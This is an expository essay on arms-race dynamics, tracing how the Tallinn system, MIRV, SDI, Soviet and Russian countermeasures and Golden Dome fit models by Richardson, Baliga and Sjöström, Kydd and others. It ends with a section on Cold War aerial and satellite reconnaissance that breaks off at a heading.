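From 1965 the agencies disagreed openly. The CIA thought the Tallinn system had little or no ability to stop ballistic missiles. The intelligence chiefs of the Army, the Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought its main purpose was more likely missile defence. In February 1966 a photograph seemed to support the chiefs. It showed a missile with a cluster of boosters and no wings, which suggested great speed and flight above the atmosphere.

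In August 1967 the CIA withdrew that reading. Later photographs had shown only winged missiles, and analysts decided that a shadow had misled them about the first one. Wings are useful only in air, so the missile's main targets were probably aircraft. The CIA gave three other reasons:

- the radars resembled those of earlier anti-aircraft systems;
- the sites had no visible storage for nuclear warheads, which analysts thought an interceptor would need;
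- the sites formed a long barrier, like earlier anti-aircraft sites, and a short-range missile defence in that pattern would have left large gaps.

General Joseph Carroll, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency, agreed that the system probably could not stop missiles, but he still considered it a danger because nobody could prove that it couldn't. The Air Force went further and judged that it could defend wide areas. A CIA officer observed at the time that these positions suited the agencies that held them. The Army would have run an American ABM system, while the Air Force wanted the new Minuteman III and had to get its missiles past Soviet defences. The Navy, whose submarines could fire from directions that the sites did not cover, agreed with the CIA.

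The dissents faded over the next few years and ended in 1971. The missile, which NATO called the SA-5, was an anti-aircraft weapon. The Soviets later exported it widely, and NATO acquired some when Germany reunified.

One argument for seeing the Tallinn system as a missile defence had been that nobody would build so large a system against high-flying bombers when the main danger came from missiles. McNamara noted that it would work best against fast, high-altitude aircraft such as the B-70 and would be useless against American bombers flying low. Lead time could explain why the Soviet Union built such a system. Like the MiG-25, it may have been an answer to the B-70. Manteuffel suggests that Soviet designers were still working against the threats of the late 1950s, when the missile programme began. American analysts then took the result for a defence against missiles.

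### McNamara on action and reaction

McNamara saw that the United States might set off the same process. In his 1966 memorandum, he advised against defending American cities from a heavy Soviet attack. He argued that the Soviet Union needed to be able to retaliate, just as the United States did, and would enlarge its missile force until it could do so again. In terms of the hedging rule, the Soviet response would have cancelled the benefit of the defense, and the United States would have spent the money without becoming safer.

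McNamara made the argument public in September 1967. The U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) quotes him on a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon", an idea that mathematical models of arms races express as a pair of equations. In the same speech he announced that the United States would build a lighter ABM system against China.

In the October 1968 estimate in the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses* (1968), American intelligence similarly attributed the Soviet defence effort mainly to the size and variety of American attack forces.

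McNamara was reacting to a defence that the Soviet Union had barely begun to build. His 1966 memorandum advised planning on the assumption that the Soviet Union would have some kind of ABM system around its major cities by the early 1970s. He admitted that the agencies could only guess at its eventual size and quality. Years later, in *Long Road to Reykjavik*, he called the assumption of a nationwide system "reasonable--but perhaps incorrect". He had thought it odd at the time that anyone would defend only one city.

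### Why the United States built MIRV

The main American countermeasure was MIRV, which puts several warheads on one missile and aims each at its own target. It let the United States exhaust a defence without building more missiles. Decoys might fail if Soviet radars were better than expected, but a defender had to shoot at every real warhead.

The United States decided to develop MIRV for both Minuteman and the Navy's new Poseidon missile in November 1964, four months after the Tallinn photographs and a few weeks before the first estimate that discussed them. Manteuffel treats the Tallinn discovery as the main reason the military embraced MIRV. Many officers had disliked it before then because they feared the government would use it to buy fewer missiles. With a Soviet defence to overcome, they could have the same number of missiles and several times as many warheads. The Minuteman III programme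 cost around $12 billion, when the annual defence budget was about $51 billion.

But MIRV had other origins. *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study of the decision, quotes congressional testimony from 1968 and 1969 by John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, and Melvin Laird, the defense secretary. Foster said the idea arose in 1961 and 1962, when planners had more Soviet targets than Minuteman missiles. Laird said Congress had been paying for MIRV research before anyone knew of the Galosh deployment.

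The physicist Richard Garwin, quoted in the same study, says McNamara wanted MIRV in case the Soviet Union built an ABM system, while the military wanted it because more warheads could destroy more targets. McNamara also found it useful in resisting the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who were asking for an American ABM system and many more missiles. MIRV helped him argue that missile defence would not work, and it gave the Chiefs more warheads without more launchers.

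In 1967 Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, compared ten 50-kiloton warheads with a single ten-megaton warhead. Together, the ten small warheads had a twentieth of the explosive power but would destroy ten times as many airfields and other unprotected targets, and 1.2 to 1.7 times as many hardened silos. Better accuracy would increase the advantage against silos.

*MIRV* (1976), a classified history by Daniel Buchonnet of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, supports this account. The National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)* summarises its findings that 1962 was the key year for the MIRV idea and that one expected benefit was a stronger American first-strike capability.

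Officials did not always explain MIRV in the same way. In June 1972 Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, told Congress in testimony quoted by the Stimson Center that MIRV had begun as a hedge against ABM. He was defending the ABM Treaty, which had just limited both sides' missile defences, and he hoped that MIRV would now matter less. Laird and Foster had spoken before the treaty existed, when the Pentagon needed to justify MIRV to a sceptical Senate. All three men had some interest in the explanations they gave.

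What the government did next is better evidence that MIRV was more than a hedge against Soviet defences. The treaty removed most of the need for such a hedge, yet according to Garwin, the United States never seriously considered giving MIRV up. *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study*, a declassified memorandum, reports a colonel's judgement that the forces already built or planned could overwhelm a far larger ABM system than the intelligence agencies then expected. He allowed for a few exceptions, including a Soviet upgrade of the Tallinn system. Tallinn probably sped up MIRV and made it easier to justify, but the search for targets would have sustained interest in MIRV anyway.

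### What Soviet MIRVs did to American silos

The Soviet Union deployed MIRVed land-based missiles in 1975, five years after the United States. The timing is consistent with a reaction, but *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) rejects the view that American programmes mainly drove Soviet ones. In 1976, Buchonnet pointed out that the Soviet Union had no extensive American or Chinese missile defence to overcome, so the usual justification for MIRV did not apply. He also thought American MIRVs had probably added to the arms race, to the extent that Soviet leaders saw them as a better means of striking first.

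MIRV let an attacker destroy more warheads with fewer missiles. Suppose an attacker assigns two warheads to each silo. If every missile on both sides has one warhead, the attacker uses ten missiles to destroy five. If the attacker's missiles carry ten warheads each and the rival's carry three, the attacker uses one missile to destroy five missiles carrying fifteen warheads. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, MIRV made an attack on silos more practical and made each silo a more valuable target. Both sides therefore had more reason to fire first in a crisis.

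By the late 1970s, many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability" in which the Soviet Union could destroy most U.S. land-based missiles. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used Soviet archives to test this fear. He found that American estimates had greatly exaggerated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of Soviet silos. The Soviet force could not have carried out a successful first strike, and the documents strongly suggest that Soviet leaders never tried to acquire that ability.

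Submarines and bombers would have survived an attack anyway, but the fear created strong support for the MX, a new American missile with ten warheads. Brendan Green and Austin Long, writing for the Stimson Center, argue that the Air Force cared first about the missile's accuracy and number of warheads, and second about whether it could survive an attack. Presidents and Congress argued for years over how to hide or protect it. In 1986 the Air Force deployed it in fixed silos, where it was as exposed as the missiles it was supposed to improve on.

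### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence that would destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil. The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), included lasers and other weapons in space. The United States never deployed the system. Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* points out that most writing about SDI has relied on American sources, which are not enough to establish how the Soviet Union responded.

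Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, reconstructs the Soviet side mainly from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee. Soviet leaders immediately and publicly accused the United States of trying to escape retaliation. Even an imperfect defence gave them reason for concern, because a system too weak to stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles left after an American first strike. The United States was also deploying more accurate missiles.

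Officials inside the Soviet government were less alarmed. The commission that oversaw the defence industry held about twenty meetings in the third quarter of 1983, and none dealt with an issue that could be linked to Reagan's proposal. Soviet engineers had worked on powerful lasers for missile defence in the 1970s but stopped in 1978 because the lasers could not destroy warheads. Another commission, led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, concluded that prototypes of such weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

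The Soviet defence industry asked for a large programme anyway. In July 1985 the leadership approved two collections of projects, one for ground-based missile defence and one for space weapons. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed to deploy a defence of its own. The industry had already started many of the projects in the 1970s, and it added nearly all its existing rockets and satellites to the list, probably to make their funding more secure.

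Some projects had little to do with SDI. The Soviet government approved Kontakt, an anti-satellite rocket carried by a fighter, in response to a similar weapon that the Americans were already testing. The approval came two weeks after that weapon's second test, in November 1984.

Soviet policy changed after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, where Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in missiles but withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. Two days later the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American missile defence. By July 1987 the military and industry had a detailed plan. Missiles could burn their engines more briefly, spin to spread a laser's heat, and release better decoys. One design gave the large SS-18 missile eight second stages, so a defender would face eight targets early in the flight. Other weapons would attack the American satellites.

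These measures were fairly cheap and mostly used technology that Soviet engineers already had. The leadership did not need to deploy them at once, because the next generation of missiles was not due until the mid-1990s and could include them if the United States went ahead, which it did not. Podvig argues that having these options gave Soviet leaders enough confidence to pursue arms reductions.

| Project | Purpose | Outcome |
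|---|---|---|
| Skif | Laser in space to attack satellites | Test craft failed to reach orbit in May 1987; work stopped by September |
| A-135 | Missile defence of Moscow | Entered experimental service in December 1989 |
| Kontakt | Anti-satellite rocket on a MiG-31 | Never reached flight tests |
| SS-18 with eight second stages | Passing an American defence | Studied, never built |
| Albatros | Missile with a gliding warhead | Missile cancelled in 1989; glider flew twice in 1990 |
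| Naryad-V | Anti-satellite weapon launched from a silo | One test in November 1990 |
| IS-MU | Improved anti-satellite weapon | In service from April 1991 to August 1993 |

The Soviet leadership's priorities for Skif changed. In 1985 it ordered engineers to speed up the test craft, even if that meant launching little more than a mock-up. By February 1987 it was worried about its position in arms talks, and officials cancelled the experiments that resembled weapons tests. A software error then made the craft fail, which probably spared Gorbachev some embarrassment.

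Some Americans credit SDI with forcing the Soviet Union into a technological race it could not afford. Podvig found no evidence that SDI, or the response to it, added substantially to Soviet military spending, because most of the expensive projects predated SDI and most of the new ones never got past the planning stage. He also concludes that SDI made arms control harder, because Soviet leaders were prepared to postpone missile cuts for as long as the United States refused to limit defences. One official's papers cannot reveal everything Soviet leaders feared, but they do show which projects the government funded and which it dropped.

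### Pershing II and Perimeter

In late 1983 the United States began deploying the Pershing II, an accurate ballistic missile, in West Germany. American officials put its range at about 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from there. Soviet planners put it at about 2,500 kilometres, enough to hit the capital within minutes and kill the leaders before they could order retaliation. Podvig notes that the Soviet Union went to great lengths to ensure that Moscow's missile defence could detect and intercept the missile. In the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, former officials recall that the high command also took America's silo-based missiles for first-strike weapons, because the silos looked so poorly protected. Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, was designed to allow retaliation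 even if the leaders were killed. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leaders failed, a small crew in a bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet engineers had begun work on Perimeter in the 1970s, so the Pershing II may have made it more urgent but cannot have prompted it.

### Status-6

The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and later placed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, mainly against North Korea. Russia had well over a thousand deployed warheads and could easily have exhausted these interceptors. But its planners worried about the same combination as in 1983, an American first strike followed by a defence against whatever survived. They also had to allow for how many interceptors the United States might build over the life of a Russian missile.

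Russia revived some of its old weapons ideas. It tested the Albatros glider again in February 2004, this time as part of its response to the new American plans. It also developed Status-6, a very large nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead. A submarine would release it far from its target, and it would cross the ocean at great depth to strike a coastal city or port. Missile defences cannot intercept it because it stays underwater.

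Russian state television showed a drawing of Status-6, a nuclear-powered torpedo, in November 2015. The Kremlin called the broadcast a mistake, but many observers suspected it was deliberate, since a retaliatory weapon deters only if the other side knows about it. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented the torpedo, later renamed Poseidon, among several new weapons he described as a response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In October 2025 he said Russia had tested one under nuclear power.

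Status-6 makes more sense as a hedge against a future American defence than against the existing one. It would arrive many hours later than a missile, so it has little value in a surprise attack on silos. But Russia could already retaliate after a first strike with its existing submarines, and a new weapon carried by submarines depends on some of the same ships and bases surviving. Domestic motives may also have contributed, as they did with MIRV, because the project gave Russian shipyards work and gave a president facing an election that month a striking weapon to show.

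### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered plans for a missile defence of the whole United States, later named Golden Dome. Earlier administrations had designed national missile defences to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea, and relied on deterrence against Russia and China. Trump wanted the new system to defend against those larger powers too. He justified the change partly by pointing to new weapons that rivals had developed, some of which Russia had presented as answers to American defences.

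In May 2025 Trump said Golden Dome would cost $175 billion and be working by the end of his term. Earlier that month, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the space interceptors alone could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over twenty years, for a system able to stop only one or two North Korean missiles. Congress provided roughly $25 billion in July, and in November the Space Force awarded the first contracts for prototype space interceptors. At the end of 2025, the space interceptors, which were the part of Golden Dome that most concerned Russia and China, consisted of plans and early prototypes.

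The high cost comes largely from orbital motion. A satellite close enough to hit a missile soon after launch is over the launch site for only a few minutes, so a defender needs a great many satellites to keep a few within reach. A rival that adds ten missiles in one place can force the defender to add hundreds of interceptors.

China and Russia objected to the American plan well before any interceptors were in space. In a joint statement on 8 May 2025, they called it deeply destabilising and said it would turn space into a battlefield. Later that month, China's foreign ministry urged the United States to abandon it. In September, Putin offered to keep to the limits of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, for a year after it was due to expire in February 2026. He warned that American preparations to put interceptors in space could undo the offer.

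These documented responses are statements and conditions, and it is harder to connect particular weapons to Golden Dome. In 2021, satellite photographs revealed hundreds of new Chinese missile silos, and China tested a glider that first entered orbit and could approach the United States from the south, away from most of its radars. Both came years before Trump's order. China may have developed them as hedges against the American defences it expected, and Trump's advisers could point to them as reasons for building those defences.

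## How one side's precaution feeds the other's fear

Golden Dome and China's new silos each gave the other side a reason to build more. American intelligence analysts rarely allowed for this kind of feedback during the Cold War. Raymond Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that they treated the Soviet threat as fixed, and hardly ever considered that Soviet leaders might be reacting to American weapons or that American estimates might enlarge the threat by shaping policy. Garthoff attributes this partly to a habit of seeing Soviet aims as mainly offensive.

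The analysts also thought it safer to estimate too high than too low. They reasoned that an underestimate could end in defeat, while an overestimate would only lead the country to arm more than it needed to. In terms of the hedging rule, they assumed that the rival's response would do no harm.

The missile figures show how a false forecast can later look true. In June 1961, US Air Force Intelligence expected up to 1,450 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1966. According to Garthoff, the Soviet force levelled off at 209 launchers in the mid-1960s, then grew again, and did not reach 1,450 until 1971. By then the United States had its 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and fear of a missile gap had sped up that programme. The sequence fits Garthoff's argument but does not prove it, because Soviet leaders had other reasons to want more missiles, including their retreat in the Cuban crisis of 1962.

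### Richardson's equations, with exaggeration added

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, put this feedback into mathematics. His equations assume that each side reacts to the arms the other really has. With one more term, each side reacts to the arms it believes the other has:

*dx/dt = k(1 + m)y − ax + g*

*dy/dt = k(1 + n)x − ay + g*

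- *x* and *y* are the two sides' levels of arms, and *dx/dt* and *dy/dt* are the rates at which those levels change.
- *k* is the strength of each side's reaction to the other's arms.
- *m* and *n* are the two sides' exaggeration. If *m* is 0.3, the first side reacts to 100 missiles as if there were 130.
- *a* is the drag from a side's own arms, mainly their cost.
- *g* covers motives for arming other than the rival's arms, such as anger over a treaty. It can be negative if relations are good.

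Richardson gave each side its own values of *k*, *a* and *g*. Here both sides have the same values, so that only their errors of perception differ.

Each side's arms level stops changing when the reaction and the other motives balance the drag. If both sides exaggerate equally, each settles at *g / (a − k(1 + m))*. If *a* = 1, *k* = 0.6 and *g* = 10, a side with an unarmed rival would settle at 10. Two sides that see each other accurately (*m* = 0) would each settle at 10 / (1 − 0.6) = 25, so 15 of each side's 25 units come from reacting to the other.

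| Side A's estimate of B | Side B's estimate of A | A settles at | B settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | 25 | 25 |
| 30% too high | Accurate | 33 | 30 |
| 30% too high | 30% too high | 45 | 45 |
| 60% too high | 60% too high | 250 | 250 |
| 70% too high | 70% too high | No stable level | No stable level |
| 30% too low | 30% too low | 17 | 17 |

When both sides exaggerate the other's arms by 30%, their own arms rise by about 80%, because each side also exaggerates the extra weapons the other builds in response. If both exaggerate by more than roughly 67%, the reaction outweighs the drag and arms grow without limit. Richardson thought that such growth could lead to war, though it could also end in bankruptcy. If only one side exaggerates, it would have to see nearly three times the real number of weapons before the race became unstable.

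The case in which only one side is mistaken comes closest to Garthoff's argument. Suppose both sides start with 25 units of arms, and side A wrongly estimates B's arms at 32.5. A builds more, B sees this accurately and responds, and B ends up at 30. A's analysts could then cite B's growth as evidence that they had been right. Although B made no mistake, it pays for five more units than it would have needed if A had estimated B's arms correctly.

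Real estimates also err in different directions for different weapons. Garthoff notes that in the mid-1950s the American agencies overestimated the growth of the Soviet submarine force and underestimated the medium bombers. The equations leave out the risk of underestimating a rival. In them, underestimation leaves both sides with fewer weapons, and a side that arms too little never suffers for it because neither side can decide to attack.

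The model also keeps *m* constant, whereas the American agencies cut their bomber and missile estimates when better evidence arrived. *Effect of Grievance on the Dynamics of Arms Race* adds a memory of past dealings that partly fades with time. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, used a version with a term for submissiveness, since arms may intimidate a rival as well as provoke it. He warned that treating large groups of people in this way was a caricature.

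The meaning of the letters is also unclear. According to Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, *x* could be spending, warships or the accuracy of missiles, and *a* could be the burden of cost or bureaucratic inertia. This vagueness lets people apply the model almost anywhere but makes it hard to refute. Statistical tests have given the model only limited support. Smith also quotes Richardson's remark that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

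### When a small doubt makes everyone arm

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) uses game theory to show that careful reasoning can cause an arms race that neither side wants.

In their model, two states decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both score zero. A state that builds bears a cost *c*, known only to that state, which includes money and what its leaders would have to give up at home. If only one state builds, it gains an advantage *μ* and the other suffers a loss *d*, which is larger than any possible cost of building.

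Nearly every state in this model likes peace best and will build only if the rival seems likely enough to build. A few have such low costs that they will build whatever the rival does. If *p* is the chance that the rival builds, a state builds when:

*c < (1 − p)μ + pd*

Suppose the loss is 100, the advantage is 0.8, and costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 80. Only the 1% of states with costs below 0.8 are committed to building. A state with a cost of 1.5 would rather not build, but it faces a 1% chance of losing 100. Building is worth about 1.8 to it, counting both the loss it might avoid and the advantage it might gain, so it builds too.

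Its rival can work this out. The chance of facing a state that builds is now 2.2%, which is enough to make states with slightly higher costs build too. The chance rises to 3.8%, then 5.7%, passes 50% after eleven rounds and reaches 100% after fourteen. These rounds are steps in each side's reasoning about the other, so no time passes between them. Both states build, although it is 98% likely that neither was committed to building.

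Baliga and Sjöström prove that every state arms if *F(c)d* is at least *c* for every possible cost of arming *c*. Here *F(c)* is the share of states with costs below *c*, and *d* is the loss a state suffers if it is unarmed and its rival is armed. The condition holds when all costs are equally likely, but it fails if states with low costs are rare enough.

For example, if the share of states with costs below *c* is *(c/80)²*, and the advantage is raised to 8 so that 1% are still committed, the same reasoning stops when about 1.3% of states arm. But if each side believes the other is more than about 57% likely to arm, the reasoning leads both to arm. Two pairs of states with identical costs and weapons could end up in opposite situations because they started with different beliefs.

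The chain of reasoning also works only if each state is unsure of the other's costs. If everyone knew that one state's costs were high, its rival would have little to fear from it, and both could almost always refrain from arming.

### What talk can and cannot do

Two states have difficulty reassuring each other just by saying that they do not intend to build, because every state, including one that is about to build, wants its rival to stay unarmed. If a peaceful message made that more likely, every state would send it, and it would carry no information about the sender's plans.

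Baliga and Sjöström found a way round this that depends on the states in the middle. These have fairly low costs, but they are not committed to building. What they want most is to match their rival, whichever way it goes. In the model, each state sends either a conciliatory message or a hostile one:

| State | Message | What it does after two conciliatory messages |
|---|---|---|
| High cost of building | Conciliatory | Refrains |
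| Fairly low cost | Hostile | Does not arise |
| Very low cost | Conciliatory | Builds |

If both states send hostile messages, neither builds, because each has learned that the other is not one of the few states committed to building. If one message is hostile and the other conciliatory, both build. A state in the middle accepts this because it then knows exactly what its rival will do. Committed states send conciliatory messages to pass as peaceful. When both messages are conciliatory, peaceful states still refrain from building, because committed states are rare and the middle states have identified themselves by sending hostile messages. When committed states are rare enough, talk reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost nothing.

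Baliga and Sjöström find all three kinds of state in history. In 1912, Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British navy, proposed that Britain and Germany suspend battleship building for a year. Germany responded with hostility, and the naval race continued. In 1935, Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of Britain's, but Hitler signed without intending to keep the agreement. British leaders could not easily measure his real strength and thought trusting him was worth the risk. In the model, trusting rivals sometimes leads to such losses but avoids races with everyone else. That tradeoff is hard to accept when the one impostor is Nazi Germany.

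Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that their model assumes mutual distrust is the danger, so it cannot settle their disagreement with deterrence theorists, who hold that weakness invites attack and that an arms race may prevent a war. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) presents a later model in which one side's toughness provokes toughness from the other when conflict would do little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, toughness tends to make the rival back down.

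### Reassurance that costs something

A state can also try to reassure its rival through its actions. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, distinguishes security seekers, which want only to be safe, from greedy states, which want to expand. Either kind may be trusting or fearful, so each side is unsure what the other wants and how frightened it is.

Many writers on arms races blame psychological bias for the way a build-up breeds suspicion. Kydd shows that perfectly rational observers would become more suspicious too. Suppose a state thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is greedy. A greedy rival would certainly build, and so would a security seeker if it were frightened. The rival then builds. How worried the state should now be depends on how many security seekers it thinks would have done the same:

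| Share of security seekers that would have built out of fear | Chance that the rival is greedy, after it builds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 71% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 22% |

A state that does not realise how frightening its own weapons are will choose a figure near the top of the table. Garthoff describes American analysts making much the same mistake. They could plainly acknowledge that Soviet leaders had defensive reasons for building weapons only in the late 1950s and early 1960s. As Soviet long-range forces grew in the late 1970s, analysts again tended to read offensive aims into them.

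By the same reasoning, a state can reassure its rival by not building weapons. If a greedy state would certainly have built them, restraint shows that the state is a security seeker. Kydd found that weak states, and states for which arms racing and war would be very damaging, are especially likely to use restraint this way. Great powers, whose weapons frighten their neighbours most, are therefore less likely to offer this reassurance.

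Kydd adds that a concession must carry a moderate risk to be persuasive. Scrapping a few obsolete missiles proves little, since a state planning an attack could spare them as well. Giving up an entire second-strike force would prove a great deal but could be suicidal. Something in between might work, if a security seeker could risk it and a greedy state could not. Verbal assurances carry the least risk. Before the First World War, Kaiser Wilhelm II told a British newspaper that Germany was building its navy against Japan. Nobody believed him, and relations with Britain got worse.

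Some distrust is justified, because greedy states exist. Kydd points out that many historians see aggressive motives in the continental powers before 1914, including Germany. If they are right, Britain's fear of the German navy was more than a misunderstanding between two peaceful countries. In a later book (2005), Kydd argued that tragic conflicts between security seekers were probably a small share of all conflicts, and that better information would make them rarer still.

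Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, disagree with Kydd (1997), whose model has only two rounds and so leaves little room for errors to build up. In a longer game, a state may misread a harmless action as hostile and retaliate. The other state doesn't know about the misreading, so it sees an unprovoked attack and responds in kind. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that a single error can keep the two in conflict for a long time, or permanently, and that this can happen with substantial probability even if errors are extremely rare.

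The Tallinn line could have produced this kind of misunderstanding. A Soviet planner who knew that the system could not stop missiles, but did not know that some American officials thought it could, would have found MIRV hard to explain as a defensive measure. The model cannot show whether anyone in Moscow reasoned this way.

### Attacking a suspected programme

So far, each side has responded to fear by building weapons, but it may also attack. A state starts a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models the case in which the rival might be developing a powerful weapon in secret.

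A weapon takes time to build, which gives the threatened state a chance to strike first. If that state could see everything, there would be no war, because the rival would know that starting a programme would bring an attack and would not start one. But if a programme might escape notice, the rival may be tempted to finish the weapon and present it as an accomplished fact. The threatened state knows this, so it may attack without firm evidence that a programme exists.

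Deciding whether to go to war is similar to applying the hedging rule, with war as the hedge. Suppose the finished weapon would cause a loss of 100. If the war would cause a loss of 5, a suspicion of just over 5% is enough. If the war would cause a loss of 60, the state needs to be more than 60% sure. If the weapon would cause a loss of only 40, a war that causes a loss of 60 makes no sense even when the state is certain.

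Debs and Monteiro apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. They argue that the United States invaded mainly to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons, which would have protected Saddam Hussein from any attempt to remove him. American leaders expected an easy victory, like the one in 1991. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had made them less confident that intelligence would warn them in time, and more afraid that Iraq might pass a weapon to terrorists. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, but their findings were ambiguous and the United States wanted conclusive proof of disarmament. Iraq turned out after the invasion to have no such weapons.

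North Korea had a real nuclear programme, and the United States did not attack it. Debs and Monteiro explain that a war would have been far more destructive, because North Korea's conventional forces could have inflicted heavy losses on the United States and its allies. A North Korean nuclear weapon would also have changed less, because the United States already had few options against North Korea. On this account, the evidence for a programme mattered less than how much harm a war would do and what it would prevent.

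Iraq made the uncertainty worse. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons after the invasion, concluded that Saddam wanted to keep Iran, Israel and his opponents at home guessing about what he had. Like Khrushchev, he gained from others' belief that he had a capability he lacked. The model has only two players, so it can't represent a bluff aimed at a third party. Debs and Monteiro reply that such bluffing cannot have been the fundamental cause of the invasion, because Saddam had been addressing several audiences for over a decade without provoking one.

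The political scientist David Lake objects that the Iraq War cannot be understood without irrationality. In his view, American leaders ignored evidence that the Iraqi programmes had ended, and Saddam misjudged how determined the United States was. Lake adds that secrecy and broken promises are always present in world politics, so they cannot explain why the United States attacked Iraq in particular. Debs and Monteiro answer that these problems vary in severity and were unusually bad in Iraq after 2001.

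Debs and Monteiro's defence is stronger on the choice of Iraq over North Korea than on the judgements behind the war. American leaders expected the war to cost far less than it did. Debs and Monteiro also concede that their framework cannot explain why the Bush administration thought an Iraqi bomb would change so much. Another government with the same intelligence could have applied the same rule and decided against war if it had thought an Iraqi bomb less dangerous.

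## How reconnaissance calmed one side and alarmed the other

The argument over Iraq was about what outsiders could not see. During the Cold War the United States had a similar problem with the Soviet Union, a much larger closed country, and in 1956 it began photographing Soviet territory from above. The photographs ended two false alarms, first about Soviet bombers and then about missiles. They also exposed a weakness that Soviet leaders had worked hard to hide and gave American planners the locations of the weapons they were counting.

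### What the cameras could see

The U-2 flew at about 70,000 feet, higher than Soviet fighters could reach, and its best camera could pick out objects less than a metre across. It first crossed Soviet territory on 4 July 1956. Soviet radar tracked it and Moscow protested within days, so President Eisenhower approved later flights sparingly, and American pilots made only 24 in four years.

The flights worked best when analysts already knew roughly where to look. On 5 August 1957 a pilot searching along a railway line in Kazakhstan photographed the Tyura Tam missile range in the distance. Three weeks later the Soviet government announced its ICBM test, and within two days another U-2 flew directly over the site. But the flights missed most of the places where the Soviet Union might deploy missiles. According to Bird and Bird, Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of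 the missile gap dispute, partly because of Soviet complaints and partly because he hoped for an arms agreement.

The last flight, on 1 May 1960, might have settled the dispute. Francis Gary Powers set out to photograph suspected launch sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, among other places, but Soviet forces shot him down before he reached them. Pictures of Yur'ya could have shown that the Soviet Union was building launch sites for a new, smaller missile, which would have undermined forecasts that assumed mass deployment of the first one.

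The Corona satellites took over that summer. They photographed the ground on film and dropped the film in capsules, which aircraft caught over the Pacific. The first thirteen launches returned no pictures. The fourteenth, in August 1960, carried 20 pounds of film and brought back more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. The early pictures were coarse, showing nothing much smaller than about 12 metres, so analysts could hope to recognise a launch complex but not a missile. In December another Corona photographed the site at Plesetsk, but analysts did not firmly identify it until 1962.

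### The September 1961 estimate

Officials called the June 1961 estimate of 50 to 100 Soviet ICBM launchers "probably too high" in a paper written before they had agreed on a new figure and later published by the State Department. The 21 September estimate, published by the State Department as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), lowered the figure to 10 to 25.

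Analysts reached the new number by comparing launch pads. Over the previous three months they had identified three ICBM complexes under construction and a possible fourth. At Yur'ya, the most advanced, they counted eight pads in four pairs. These resembled a simple pair at Tyura Tam that lorries could supply by road. The SS-6, the only ICBM then in service, moved by rail and needed much heavier equipment, so the analysts concluded that the new complexes were for a smaller missile. That missile was still in testing, and about half the launches of new types that year had failed. The complexes would add little to Soviet strength until the missile was ready, probably in late 1962.

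Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the CIA and the British, had already reported in the spring of 1961 that the Soviet ICBM force hardly existed and that Khrushchev was bluffing. His reports alone did not persuade the agencies to abandon their forecasts, but they matched what the satellites found.

Analysts could now build a forecast from things they had counted. For the high figure in mid-1963, they assumed eight complexes under construction and four more soon to start, with eight launchers each, and added the 25 launchers that might already exist, for a total of 121. For the low figure, they assumed eight complexes in all and ten existing launchers, for a total of 74. They rounded the range to 75 to 125, and the later count for mid-1963 was 91. They had also learned from Yur'ya that a complex took about two years to build, so regular satellite passes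 could give long warning of any new one.

Doubt remained because the agencies had good coverage of only a little more than half the areas where missiles were most likely to be. Air Force Intelligence used that doubt to argue that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and would have about 250 in mid-1963. It reasoned partly that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy implied a large missile force, when in fact Khrushchev was bluffing to make up for the missiles he lacked.

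The relief was also mainly American, because the same photographs supported the existing estimate of 250 to 300 Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. Nor could photographs of building sites show what the Soviet government would order next. After satellites corrected the earlier overestimate, the forecasts of the 1960s were too low. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, they failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force.

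### Open Skies and the end of the bluff

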